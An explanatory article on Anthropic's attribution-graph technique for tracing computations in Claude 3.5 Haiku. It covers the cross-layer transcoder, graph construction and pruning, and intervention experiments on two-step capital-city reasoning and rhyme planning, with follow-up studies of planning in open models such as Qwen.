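# Planning, arithmetic and hallucination circuits found by attribution graphs in Claude 3.5 Haiku

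## What is an attribution graph, and how was it used on Claude 3.5 Haiku?

An attribution graph is a diagram of how a language model produced a single next word for a single prompt. It shows which internal components were active, which of them affected which others, and how strongly. Researchers at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, published the version of the technique described here on 27 March 2025 and applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model. The work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to describe the computations inside neural networks in terms people can follow. These computations come from training, which adjusts a model's numerical weights until its predictions are good but doesn't show how the weights produce those predictions.

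*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which was developed largely on an 18-layer research model, and measures how well it works. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), published the same day by nearly the same people, applies it to Haiku in case studies ranging from rhyme to arithmetic to medical diagnosis. Anthropic's summary for general readers, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), compares the method to a microscope. Lindsey and colleagues present each case as an existence proof that a certain mechanism operates on a certain prompt. They chose the cases from those where the tool worked, about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

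Anthropic released 3.5 Haiku in October 2024, and it was still the company's lightweight production model when the papers appeared. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the company retired it on 19 February 2026 and recommended Haiku 4.5 in its place. Anthropic has since released Haiku 5.5. Outside researchers could never have repeated the experiments on 3.5 Haiku, because the method needs access to a model's internals and Anthropic does not publish them. They can, however, run the method on open models. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* announced free software for drawing attribution graphs of models such as Google's Gemma-2-2b and Meta's Llama-3.2-1b.

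### Tokens, layers and features

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words, fragments of words, and special characters such as line breaks. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between token positions, so the vector at the last word of a sentence can carry information about the first. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) then processes each position separately, using many simple units called neurons. Both parts add their results to the existing vector, and this running total is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. Each pass through the stack produces one new token, which is added to the text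 for the next pass.

Studying an MLP one neuron at a time mostly fails, because a typical neuron responds to several unrelated things. The leading explanation, called superposition, is that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons. It therefore spreads each concept over many neurons, so each neuron helps represent many concepts.

So the researchers look for features instead. A feature is a direction in the model's internal activity, meaning a fixed pattern across many neurons that can be present more or less strongly. Useful features are active on few inputs and often stand for a recognisable concept. To label a feature, a researcher reads passages on which it is strongly active and looks for what they share. One Haiku feature, for instance, is active on tokens that end in the digit 6, as well as on "six" and "June". Features in the late layers are often easier to label by their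 effect on the output. The papers give these features names of the form "say X", so a "say Austin" feature is one that raises the probability of the token "Austin".

The feature labels are human judgements, and some are rough. In a graph for a question about Michael Jordan, Ameisen and colleagues kept a feature that activates more strongly on the word "synergy" than on his name, because the Jordan part was what mattered for that prompt. Lindsey and colleagues concede that the concept of a feature is still fuzzy.

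### The cross-layer transcoder

Researchers find features by training a second network on the model's activity. The best-known kind, the sparse autoencoder, learns to reconstruct a layer's activity from a large dictionary of features, using only a few at a time. This identifies the concepts present at one point in the model, but it doesn't provide a simple way to trace how they lead to the concepts in the next layer, because the MLPs in between still consist of uninterpretable neurons. A transcoder instead learns to produce an MLP's output from its input, so it can replace the MLP, with features in place of neurons.

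Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature takes its input at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and of every later one. Two equations define it. The first gives the activity of the features:

$$\mathbf{a}^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}\left(W_{enc}^{\ell}\,\mathbf{x}^{\ell}\right)$$

Here $\ell$ is the number of a layer, and $\mathbf{x}^{\ell}$ is the original model's residual stream at that layer, for one token. $W_{enc}^{\ell}$ is the encoder matrix, which holds for each feature the direction it responds to, and $\mathbf{a}^{\ell}$ is the resulting list of feature activations. JumpReLU is a function that sets every value below a threshold to zero and leaves larger values as they are, so most features on most tokens are exactly zero. The second equation turns the features back into an MLP output:

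$$\mathbf{\hat{y}}^{\ell} = W_{dec}^{1 \to \ell}\,\mathbf{a}^{1} + W_{dec}^{2 \to \ell}\,\mathbf{a}^{2} + \cdots + W_{dec}^{\ell \to \ell}\,\mathbf{a}^{\ell}$$

$\mathbf{\hat{y}}^{\ell}$ is the transcoder's reconstruction of $\mathbf{y}^{\ell}$, the true output of the original MLP at layer $\ell$. The sum has one term for each layer from the first through $\ell$. Each $W_{dec}$ is a decoder matrix whose superscript gives the layer the features come from and the layer they contribute to. For instance, $W_{dec}^{2 \to \ell}$ maps the activations of layer 2's features to their contribution to the output at layer $\ell$.

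Training pushes down the sum of two penalties:

$$L_{\text{MSE}} = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \left\|\mathbf{\hat{y}}^{\ell} - \mathbf{y}^{\ell}\right\|^2 \qquad L_{\text{sparsity}} = \lambda \sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \tanh\left(c \cdot \left\|\mathbf{W}_{dec,i}^{\ell}\right\| \cdot a_i^{\ell}\right)$$

The left expression measures how far the reconstructions are from the true outputs, over all $L$ layers. The right one discourages the transcoder from using many features at once. $N$ is the number of features per layer, $a_i^{\ell}$ is the activation of feature $i$ at layer $\ell$, and $\mathbf{W}_{dec,i}^{\ell}$ is all of that feature's decoder vectors joined into one. The researchers set $\lambda$, the weight of the whole penalty, and $c$, which controls how quickly it levels off, by hand. Since tanh rises from 0 and levels off at 1, a strongly active feature adds little more to the penalty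 than a moderately active one, so the penalty works roughly as a count of active features.

The transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features across all layers, and training it took about 16 billion tokens of text. On average, about 235 features are active per token. The transcoder's normalised reconstruction error is 21.7 per cent, so by that measure it fails to capture about a fifth of what Haiku's MLPs do.

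The cross-layer design keeps the graphs short. Models often strengthen the same piece of information from layer to layer, and a separate transcoder for each layer represents this as a long chain of near-identical features. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", per-layer transcoders for the 18-layer model gave a path of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer transcoder collapsed these into features in layer 1. In the same comparison, the average path from prompt to output was 2.3 steps long, against 3.7 with per-layer transcoders. However, Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that a shortcut in the transcoder may not exist in the original model. The rest of the procedure does not depend on the cross-layer design. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses per-layer transcoders to apply the method to models that handle images as well as text.

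### From transcoder to graph

The replacement model is the original model with the transcoder substituted for every MLP. For the 18-layer research model, the best replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on half of a set of test prompts that excluded easy cases. That is impressive for a network made of readable parts, but the replacement model is still far too unreliable for explaining a particular answer, because small errors in early layers grow into large ones later.

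The researchers therefore build a local replacement model, which is valid for one prompt only. They run the original model on the prompt and, for every layer and token position, compute the difference between the MLP's output and the transcoder's. They add this difference back in as a constant. These constants appear in the graph as error nodes, which represent parts of the model's activity that have effects but no interpretation. The researchers also record the attention patterns (how much each position drew on each earlier one) and the factors by which the model rescales its vectors between layers, and hold both fixed at their recorded values.

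After these steps, the local replacement model produces exactly the output Haiku produced. The construction guarantees this match, so it isn't evidence that the transcoder computes things the way the MLPs do. Ameisen and colleagues compare this to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point and diverges from it elsewhere.

Freezing the attention patterns has a second purpose. Once they are fixed, everything that lies between one feature and the next is multiplication by constants and addition, so a feature's direct effect on a later feature becomes a single well-defined number. This number is the weight of an edge in the graph:

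$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\,w_{s \to t} = a_s \sum_{\ell_s \leq \ell < \ell_t} \left(W_{dec,\,s}^{\ell_s \to \ell}\right)^{T} J_{c_s,\,\ell \to c_t,\,\ell_t}^{\blacktriangledown}\, W_{enc,\,t}^{\ell_t}$$

Here $s$ is the source feature and $t$ is the target feature. $A_{s \to t}$ is the edge weight, $a_s$ is how active the source feature was on this prompt, and $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of their connection. The source is at layer $\ell_s$ and token position $c_s$, and the target is at layer $\ell_t$ and position $c_t$. $W_{dec,\,s}^{\ell_s \to \ell}$ is the vector that the source feature adds to the residual stream at layer $\ell$ (the $T$ transposes it into a row so that the multiplication works), and $W_{enc,\,t}^{\ell_t}$ is the direction the target responds to. $J^{\blacktriangledown}$ is a Jacobian, a matrix that describes how a change in the residual stream at the source's position would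 affect the residual stream at the target's. The triangle means that the researchers computed it with the MLPs blocked and the attention patterns and rescaling factors frozen.

The edge from a source to a target is the source's activation multiplied by the strength of the connection between them. The connection measures how well the source's output at a given layer, carried along the frozen attention paths to the target, lines up with what the target responds to, summed over all the layers the source writes to before the target is reached. In an invented example, a source with activation 3 and a connection of 0.2 has an edge of 0.6 to the target. If the target's only other input is an edge of −0.1, the two sum to 0.5, and the target is active if 0.5 is over its threshold. The same holds for every feature, so the edges into a feature account completely for its activity. Influence that passes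 through a third feature appears as a path of two edges and isn't counted in the direct edge.

The graph starts at the prompt tokens and error nodes, runs through the active features, and ends at the most likely output tokens. Each feature has a separate node for every position where it is active. The graph includes enough output tokens to cover 95 per cent of the probability, up to ten. Error nodes have no inputs, so tracing back from an output stops at any error node it reaches. Because the attention patterns are frozen, the graph shows what information moved from one position to another but not why.

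### Pruning and grouping

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. To cut it down, the researchers score every node by its total influence on the output, over paths of any length. They take the absolute value of each edge weight and scale the edges into each node so that they add up to 1. If $M$ is the resulting table of direct influences, then $M^2$ holds the influences that take two steps, $M^3$ those that take three, and the total is

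$$B = M + M^2 + M^3 + \cdots = (I - M)^{-1} - I$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. They then keep the most influential nodes until these account for about 80 per cent of the influence on the output, and thin out the edges by a similar rule set at 98 per cent. Ameisen and colleagues call these thresholds arbitrary; they picked them by eye to give graphs a person could read. The number of nodes typically falls by a factor of ten and the number of edges by a factor of about 500.

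That still often leaves hundreds of nodes, many of them near-duplicates. In one graph, three separate features were active on the word "Digital", each for a different capitalisation or context. The prompt asked for an acronym, so all that mattered was that the word begins with D. The researchers therefore merge such features by hand into a supernode and add up their edges. They tried to automate this by clustering but found no method that covered the range of groupings they needed. Anthropic put the work at a few hours of human effort per prompt, for prompts of only tens of words. The tidy diagrams in the papers, with half a dozen labelled boxes, therefore depend a good deal on the judgement of whoever grouped the features.

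### Interventions

A finished graph is a hypothesis about how Haiku works, because it describes the local replacement model and Haiku might do the same job by other means. To test it, researchers change the activity of a supernode in the original model while it runs and check whether the output changes as expected from the graph. The papers call this an intervention. The same idea is common elsewhere in the field, where it is called steering.

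The researchers run the original model on the prompt and record the output of each MLP. They then choose a layer and run the model again, replacing each MLP output up to that layer with the recorded output plus some multiple of what the chosen features write there. Beyond that layer, the MLPs run as normal on the resulting input. Adding a feature's vector at every layer as the model runs would be simpler, but it could count the feature's effect twice, since a change at layer 2 may already cause part of the change to be added at layer 3.

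Some results of such an experiment are almost guaranteed. Suppose that in the graph feature A excites feature B, B excites C, and C raises the probability of some word. If the researchers suppress A, activity in B will drop more or less by arithmetic, because the edge from A to B came from the same frozen linear path. It is more informative to see whether C's activity and the word's probability also drop. Lindsey and colleagues therefore regard the effect on the model's actual output as the most important evidence, and it is the evidence to look for in each case study.

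The researchers also fixed the labels and groupings before they measured the effects of interventions, which kept them from regrouping features until an experiment gave the result they wanted. They had more freedom in choosing the strength of an intervention, a choice Ameisen and colleagues describe as somewhat ad hoc. Setting a feature to zero was often too weak to change the output, so they usually set it to a negative multiple of its original value; "−2×" means minus twice that value. They suspect this was necessary because the features capture only part of the mechanism. They also tried several layers and typically used the one with the largest effect. Because they chose strengths and layers this way, the direction of an effect and the particular word the model outputs are more informative than the size of the effect.

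### An example: the capital of the state containing Dallas

Given the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Haiku gives "Austin" a probability of 98 per cent. A person would work this out in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital. A language model might do the same within a single pass, before it writes anything. Or it might have learned from similar sentences in training to go straight from "Dallas" and "capital" to "Austin", without representing Texas at all. Both methods give the same answer, so asking the model more questions of this kind can't easily show which one it uses.

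Lindsey and colleagues computed the graph and sorted its features into groups called supernodes. The "capital" group contains four features that are most active on the exact word, along with broader ones, including one active on words for a capital in Turkish, Hindi and Indonesian. The "say a capital" group contains features that raise the probability of capital cities in general. The "Texas" group contains features for various contexts related to the state, none specific to Dallas or Austin. One feature in the "say Austin" group is active on text about landmarks in central Texas; they included it because "Austin" is the token it promotes most.

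The graph shows the two-step route between these groups. The Dallas features, and to a lesser extent features for the word "state", activate the Texas features. In parallel, the capital features activate "say a capital". Texas and "say a capital" then together raise the probability of "Austin", partly directly and partly through "say Austin". The graph also has an edge from Dallas to "say Austin" that bypasses Texas, so it gives some support to both candidate explanations.

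The interventions supported the main routes in the graph. When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, activity in the Texas and "say Austin" features fell, while "say a capital" hardly changed. Haiku still named a state capital, but the wrong one, with Albany at 34 per cent and Sacramento at 33. When they suppressed the capital features, "say a capital" dropped and the Texas features changed little. Suppressing "say a capital" led to completions that aren't capitals.

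A more demanding test is to replace the middle step with a different one. The researchers ran the matching prompt about Oakland, noted which features took the place of the Texas group, and found a set for California. They then returned to the Dallas prompt, pushed the Texas features to −2×, and switched on the California features at twice their activity on the Oakland prompt. With the word "Dallas" still in the prompt, Haiku answered "Sacramento" with a probability of 97 per cent. The same operation worked with features from four other prompts:

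| City in the other prompt | Features put in place of Texas | Strength | Haiku's top answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oakland | California | 2× | Sacramento | 97% |
| Savannah | Georgia | 2× | Atlanta | 78% |
| Vancouver | British Columbia | 8× | Victoria | 92% |
| Shanghai | China | 8× | Beijing | 66% |
| Thessaloniki | Byzantine Empire | 8× | Constantinople | 93% |

The last three needed four times the strength. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that a province, a country or an empire fits less naturally into a circuit that was processing a US state. This seems reasonable, since the prompt asks about "the state containing Dallas".

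It is hard to see how Haiku could produce these results if it had only memorised that Dallas goes with Austin. The researchers changed only which place the middle features represented, and the model produced the right capital for each new place, including one that no sentence about Dallas would have led to. Something in the later layers must turn a representation of a territory into the name of its capital. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that this two-step reasoning exists alongside the shortcut, the direct edge from Dallas, but the swaps don't measure how much each contributes. The swaps set the Texas features to minus twice their normal value and the rival features to at least double strength, which was bound to give the two-step route more weight than it normally has.

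## Does Claude 3.5 Haiku choose its rhyme before it writes the line?

A line of rhyming verse has to make sense and end on the right sound. Poets often choose the last word first and build the line towards it. A language model writes one token at a time and is trained mostly to predict the next one, so it isn't obvious that it would plan ahead in a similar way. Lindsey and colleagues studied this with a prompt that asks for a rhyming couplet and supplies the first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," followed by a line break. When they take the most likely token at each step, Haiku continues with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

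Two strategies could produce this line. A model that improvises writes the beginning without regard to the rhyme, then looks for a last word that both rhymes and fits what it has just written. A model that plans picks a candidate for the last word before it starts the line, based on the rhyme and the subject, and then writes the line so that the word fits at the end.

Improvising and planning can lead to the same couplet, so the verse alone can't show which one Haiku did, but they should produce different internal activity. If Haiku improvises, the features responsible for "rabbit" should cluster at the end of the second line, with one path contributing the sound and another the meaning. Anthropic says its team expected this circuit. If Haiku plans, features for "rabbit" should already be active before it writes "His", and changing them at that point should alter both the last word and the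 words leading up to it.

### From the sound to the word

Lindsey and colleagues computed an attribution graph backwards from the final "rabbit". An important part of the graph is on the newline token between the two lines. Features on "it", the last word of the first line, activate a group of features for rhymes with the sounds "eet", "it" and "et". This group activates features on the newline for "rabbit" and "habit", two words that would complete the rhyme. Those features have positive edges to "say rabbit" features at the end of the second line, just before Haiku produces the last word.

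The full graph is messier and has groups of features for other parts of the sound, including one for words that contain "ab", such as "grab". A late feature is also active just before "rabbit", where it lowers the probability of that token and raises the probabilities of "ra" and "bit". Lindsey and colleagues often find features of this kind in the last layers and suspect that they regulate the model's confidence, but are unsure of their exact role.

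The newline is a sensible place for a plan because anything represented there can influence the whole second line. Attention carries information only from earlier tokens to later ones, and Haiku predicts the first word of the second line at the newline. Haiku also stores information at line breaks and punctuation in tasks other than writing verse. For example, features for harmful requests are often active on the line breaks between a user's message and the reply.

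So the graph is what we would expect if Haiku plans ahead, with the word represented six words before Haiku writes it. To test whether Haiku itself works this way, the researchers changed features on the newline, which they call the planning site, and observed what Haiku wrote.

### Changing the features on the newline

The researchers ran each intervention in two ways. In the last-word test, they kept the second line up to "His hunger was like a starving" and measured how likely each final word was. In the whole-line test, they let Haiku write the entire second line and used 500 samples to estimate how often it ended with each word.

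| Change on the newline | Endings in the last-word test | Endings in the whole-line test |
|---|---|---|
| None | rabbit 81%, habit 19% | habit 34%, it 34%, rabbit 22% |
| Suppress "rabbit" | habit 95%, rabbit 2% | it 44%, habit 26%, rabbit 2% |
| Suppress "rabbit" and "habit" | "crab, it" 7%, rat 6% | it 30%, gift 1%, bit 1% |
| Suppress both, inject "green" | green 17%, "gremlin green" 14%, "rat's green" 10% | green 73%, sheen 3% |
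| Suppress the "it" rhyme | jaguar 35%, cobra 21% | blabber 5%, grabber 4% |
| Suppress the "it" rhyme, inject an "ee" rhyme | chimpanzee 42%, flea 10% | glee 14%, see 5% |

In the last-word test, suppressing the "rabbit" features turned an 81 per cent preference for "rabbit" into a 95 per cent preference for "habit", the other candidate active on the newline. "His hunger was like a starving habit" is a poor line, and a model that chose its rhyme only at the end, based on both sound and sense, would have had good reason to look for a starving animal instead. With both candidates suppressed, Haiku had no clear favourite.

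The rhyme evidently determines which candidate words appear on the newline. In the remaining rows of the table, the researchers changed the features for the rhyming sound. When they suppressed those features, activity in the "rabbit" and "habit" features fell below a tenth of normal, and Haiku ended the line with "jaguar" or "cobra", which fit the meaning but don't rhyme with "grab it". When they put in features for an "ee" sound, it chose "chimpanzee". The "rabbit" features are therefore unlikely to be active merely because the poem mentions carrots. "Habit" was active alongside "rabbit", and it has no special connection with carrots.

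The results are less tidy when Haiku writes the whole line. Suppressing "rabbit" cut the share of lines ending in that word from 22 per cent to 2. The share ending in "habit" also fell, from 34 per cent to 26, which is more than chance would explain in samples of 500. Lines ending in "it" rose by ten percentage points, and rarer endings such as "regret" made up the rest of the difference. Anthropic's summary says that without the "rabbit" concept Haiku writes a line ending in "habit". That holds when the line already begins "His hunger was", but when Haiku chooses its own opening, suppressing "rabbit" leads to more lines that end in neither word, such as "So with his beak, he quickly nabbed it".

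The account doesn't fully explain these endings in "it". They make up a third of the unsteered lines, and they barely decline when the researchers suppress both "rabbit" and "habit". They also need some preparation, because in "he was gonna stab it" the word that has to match "grab" comes just before the end. The features for an "ab" sound might be responsible. When the researchers suppressed the "it" rhyme in the whole-line test, the most common endings were "blabber" and "grabber", which keep the "ab". But Lindsey and colleagues describe no graph for a line that ends in "it", so whether Haiku plans those lines is an open question.

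### Where the intervention works

If the model represents its plan at the newline, the same intervention at other tokens should have little effect. The researchers tested this by suppressing the "rabbit" and "habit" features and injecting a "green" feature at one token at a time. The "green" feature came from a separate poem, where it represented a planned word. The probability that the line would end in "green" rose only when they intervened at the newline.

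Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, separates three claims that this result combines: the intervention works at only one position, that position is the newline rather than the one next to the output, and features for the planned word are active there before the line begins. The first claim alone would not show planning, because an intervention immediately before the last word can change that word even in a model that has planned nothing. Jacopin found this pattern in several smaller open models. In Haiku, the intervention works a whole line before the word it changes.

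Steering with the "green" feature failed at the other positions. It had no effect even directly before the last word, where it should have worked best if it simply made Haiku say "green" next. The feature seems to matter only on the newline, where later positions can draw on it. However, this experiment covers a single poem, and as Jacopin points out, Lindsey and colleagues give no figure for how strongly they steered in it.

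### Writing towards the word

A model could store "rabbit" at the newline, write the line without using it, and then output it at the end. That would be forward planning, in which an early representation of a word causes the word to appear later. Backward planning also requires that representation to shape the words in between.

To look for backward planning, the researchers computed a second graph for the word "like" after "His hunger was". The "rabbit" features on the newline appear in this graph too. They activate features for a comparison that ends in a noun, which are typically active just before phrases such as "like a", and these features raise the probability of "like". The planned rhyme "rabbit" therefore helps select a word that comes three words before it. The graph also contains features for approaching the end of a rhyming line.

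A line that begins "His hunger was" needs a simile or some similar device to end in "rabbit", but it can call hunger a habit directly. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features at −10× and let Haiku continue from "His hunger was", it dropped the simile and wrote "a powerful habit". The next word changed from "like" to "a", and the new construction suited "habit", the remaining candidate. If "rabbit" had mattered only at the end of the line, Haiku would still have written "like a starving" and then ended with another noun.

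The "green" results support the same reading. In the last-word test, Haiku had to continue from "like a starving", where "green" hardly fits. The three most common endings with "green" made up 41 per cent of the completions, and two of them added a noun before it, as in "gremlin green". In the whole-line test, 73 per cent of the lines ended in "green", even though the researchers injected the feature at 5× strength instead of 15×. Haiku could choose an opening that led to the word, such as "evaded the farmer, so youthful and green". If the intervention acted only on the last word, there would be no reason to expect it to work better when Haiku was free to write the rest of the line.

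Steering had side effects. Lindsey and colleagues print twelve examples from the two whole-line conditions in which both candidates were suppressed. All twelve begin in lower case, and nine begin with "de", mostly in words such as "delighted" and "debating". The unsteered examples all begin with a capital. Haiku also predicts the first word of the line at the newline, so forcing features there to −10× probably disturbed that prediction directly. Some of the change in wording may therefore come from this disturbance rather than the new plan. The switch from "like" to "a" is cleaner evidence, because the opening of the line was already fixed and Haiku produced an ordinary English phrase.

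### Injecting a word into other poems

All of these experiments use the carrot couplet. To see whether the mechanism extends to other poems, Lindsey and colleagues injected the planned-word features for "rabbit" and "green" from the earlier experiments into a random sample of 25 poems. Haiku ended its line with the injected word in 70 per cent of cases. If each poem received each word once, that is 35 successes out of 50, with a margin of error of roughly 13 percentage points.

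One poem begins "The silver moon casts its gentle light," and Haiku's own second line ended in "night". With "green" injected, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", and with "rabbit" injected, it wrote "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit". In a poem about a bot named Claude whose responses "were never flawed", injecting the same two words produced "who tried to be helpful and green" and "Who loved to chat like a rabbit".

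None of these endings rhymes, neither "light" with "green" nor "flawed" with "rabbit". In the unsteered couplet, the rhyming sound selects the candidate words, which then guide the line. Injecting a word skips the selection, and Haiku apparently doesn't check whether the injected word rhymes. It writes a fairly sensible line leading to whatever word is represented at the newline.

Three of the four successful lines that Lindsey and colleagues print for "rabbit" also repeat the simile, using "like a" to introduce the animal. Four lines are weak evidence, but the pattern fits the path from "rabbit" to comparison phrases in the graph for "like".

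One of those four lines ends in "hare" rather than "rabbit". For a poem about clouds and rain, Haiku wrote "Soft and slow like a timid hare", which Lindsey and colleagues list among their successes. They describe the test as having the line end with the injected word, so taken literally this line is a failure. They don't give a scoring rule. They may have accepted close synonyms, in which case the rate for the exact word is somewhat below 70 per cent, or the line may be in the table by mistake.

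The feature seems to carry some of the meaning of "rabbit" as well as the word's identity, because a feature for the token alone would give Haiku little reason to write "hare". Haiku can then plan roughly what the line will end on and settle the exact word as it writes. But a feature that merely made the line be about rabbits could also lead to "hare", so this example is weaker evidence of planning than a line that ends in the exact word. The "green" lines are harder to explain as a change of subject. A bot that tries "to be helpful and green" isn't a natural topic, and "green" seems to be there only because the line has to end on it.

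### Is it planning or only prediction?

Researchers have often predicted words a model has yet to write by training a probe, a small classifier that takes the model's internal activity as input. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, argue that such predictions aren't sufficient evidence of planning. A model that always produces the same token, or that counts 0, 2, 4, 6, is easy to predict many tokens ahead, but neither task requires a plan. Probes can also pick up information that the model never uses.

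They propose two causal conditions instead. The model must have an internal representation of a word or concept that causes it to produce that word or concept more than one token later. The same representation must also cause the model to produce a context in which the word fits. Their example is a model that continues "The capital of Texas" with "is Austin". The model may well represent "Austin" as soon as it reads "Texas", and removing that representation may well prevent it from saying "Austin". But "is" would follow whatever the capital is. Unless the representation of "Austin" also helps to produce "is", the model has prepared its answer early without meeting the second condition.

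In the carrot couplet, "like" depends on the later word "rabbit", whereas "is" in the Texas sentence doesn't depend on the word that comes later. Suppressing the "rabbit" features removes "like" and nearly eliminates "rabbit" as an ending. The carrot couplet therefore meets both conditions, and the evidence includes experiments on Haiku itself, not only edges in a graph.

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, set a more detailed test and use the same couplet to explain it. A feature counts as planning for a later word if it promotes that word and if subtracting it at an early position changes the next token, changes at least one token on the way to the word, and removes the word. The word must also be absent from the prompt, since otherwise the feature might only reflect attention to something the model has already read. They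 exclude cases in which steering produces nonsense, because the damage to the text could be what removed the word. If a feature influences its word only at the position just before that word, it counts as improvisation.

The "rabbit" example fits this test well. The word isn't in the prompt, and suppressing it turned "like a starving rabbit" into "a powerful habit", which changed the next word, the construction and the ending together. The test would leave the lines that end in "it" undecided, because "it" is already in the prompt. The method for recognising candidate features doesn't carry over directly, because Nainani and colleagues use the tokens a feature promotes, whereas Lindsey and colleagues describe the "green" feature by the text that activates it, which is the word "green" in many contexts, including misspellings.

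Haiku's success on these criteria should not count as independent confirmation, because both teams based their definitions on the Haiku result and Ameisen worked on the original study. The definitions are more useful for making the claim precise enough that other researchers can test it on other models and could find that it doesn't hold.

Lindsey and colleagues also argue that "rabbit" and "habit" behave more like options than forecasts, because Haiku has both candidates active at once and the researchers can steer it from one to the other. A representation that only forecast the model's output would not need to influence that output. How Haiku weighs the candidates is less clear. Nothing in the experiments suggests that it drafts a line for each and compares the results. Lindsey and colleagues describe what Haiku does as a basic form of planning, which seems fair if planning means that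 a goal comes first and shapes the steps towards it.

### How often does it happen?

Lindsey and colleagues found planned-word features in only about half of the poems they examined. They suggest that the transcoder may lack features for some planned words, or that Haiku may sometimes write without a plan. The graphs alone can't distinguish between these explanations, because a plan for a word with no transcoder feature would be hidden in the error nodes, and the newline would look the same as if Haiku were improvising.

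The 25-poem test doesn't settle this either, because Haiku may use an injected word as a plan even in poems where it would not have formed one by itself. Still, injection worked in 70 per cent of a random sample, a larger share than the half in which the researchers found planned words. Haiku can therefore probably take an ending from the newline in some poems where nobody has found one there. Training seems unlikely to have produced that ability unless useful words appeared on the newline fairly often. This is only slight evidence that missing features are the explanation, since features at several times their usual strength may have effects that ordinary activity does not.

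Anthropic's summary says that Claude "will plan what it will say many words ahead". The paper says that planning appears to occur in a few specific examples and is likely, but not certain, to be more widespread. The evidence supports the paper's more cautious wording. Haiku can plan a rhyme and did so in the carrot couplet, but nobody has measured how often it does so without intervention.

### Ordinary features in an unusual place

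Lindsey and colleagues found no features specific to planning a word. The "rabbit" features on the newline appear to be the same ones that are active when Haiku reads about rabbits. This helps their case because they could label the features from unrelated texts, so the label "rabbit" doesn't depend on how anyone interprets the poem. The features count as a plan because they are active on the newline, before Haiku writes the line, and influence what it writes.

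If the representation of a planned rabbit is much like that of a rabbit in the text, something else must cause the later layers to treat the planned one as the end of the coming line. This could be its position, since the newline ends a line of verse and Haiku may have learned to look there for an ending when it writes the next one. The features for approaching the end of a rhyming line may also play a part. But the graph is built with attention patterns frozen, so it doesn't explain why the model looks back at the newline and retrieves "rabbit" at the end of the line, or at the point where it writes "like".

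## Do other language models plan their rhymes in the same way?

In 2026 several teams looked for planned rhymes in three families of models whose weights are public: Alibaba's Qwen, Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama. The models have between 0.6 billion and 70 billion weights, and their names usually give the number, so Gemma 3 27B has 27 billion. Most of the larger ones can complete a rhyming couplet, and there is some evidence that they choose words to lead up to the rhyme. But Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B are the only ones in which researchers have clearly changed the rhyme by intervening on the newline, as Lindsey and colleagues did in Haiku.

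### Planning one word ahead

Hanna and Ameisen began with a task much easier than a couplet. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", a model should continue with "an accountant". The right article depends on a noun the model hasn't written yet. If a representation of "accountant" causes both the noun and the "an" before it, the model meets both of their conditions for latent planning.

They tested five Qwen-3 models, from 0.6B to 14B, on 458 descriptions of jobs and objects, 105 of which called for "an". Every model was right on more than 80 per cent of the "a" cases, but "a" is the more common article, and a model could score well by always choosing it, as the two smallest did. Only the 14B model got more than 80 per cent of the "an" cases right. The smaller models often identified the answer but did not choose the article to fit it. In a similar task about animals leaving a group,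 they worked out the number but did not use it to choose the verb, producing phrases like "there are 1 dog".

In the 14B model's attribution graph, features for accounting are active on the word "is" and feed into features that promote "an". When Hanna and Ameisen set such planning features to zero, the models did worse on the "an" cases. When they raised the features to five times their normal activity on cases the models had got wrong, the models did much better, even the 4B and 8B ones. Raising randomly chosen features didn't help.

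They also tested a simpler explanation, that the accounting features promote "an" directly because the two happen to point in similar directions. They froze all the other features so that the accounting features could only act on the output directly. Since the effect shrank sharply, much of it must pass through intermediate features, such as those that promote the article.

The results in other languages were mixed. The interventions had little effect on the Spanish articles "el" and "la", apparently because Qwen has few planning features for them. Chinese uses measure words that vary with the noun that follows, a little like "loaf" in "a loaf of bread". In ten Chinese sentences with measure words, swapping in the features of a different noun produced that noun's measure word in up to 52 per cent of trials. Open models can therefore meet both conditions for planning, but in these tasks the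 plan only has to shape the word just before its target.

### How Qwen finds its rhyme

For the couplets, Hanna and Ameisen used 985 opening lines that Qwen-3 32B wrote on 43 topics, so the models were unlikely to have memorised them. The 14B model completed about 60 per cent with a proper rhyme, or about 80 per cent including rhymes in which only the vowel matches.

They then traced graphs back from the rhyming words. In the larger models, there is little sign of a plan when the second line begins. A few tokens before the end, features that represent nearing the end of a line of verse become active. They make the model attend to the end of the first line, where there are features for the rhyming sound. After "Fury burns where calm once stayed", for example, features for "-ayed" move into the second line and lead to "laid". This is close to the improvising circuit that Anthropic's team had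 expected to find in Haiku.

The graphs for Haiku don't explain what makes the model look back at the right moment, but there is now a partial explanation for Qwen. When Hanna and Ameisen boosted the near-the-end features early in the second line, most of the models rhymed more than two tokens too soon, and sometimes they kept rhyming, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray". Suppressing the features made the larger models rhyme less than 20 per cent of the time on couplets they had previously rhymed correctly.

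To change the rhyme itself, the researchers intervened at the end of the first line, suppressing the features for its sound and adding features for another couplet's sound at seven times their original activity. The 8B and 14B models switched to the new rhyme in about 40 per cent of cases. That rate is fair, given that the models rhyme only about 60 per cent of the time without intervention, and Hanna and Ameisen count it as forward planning.

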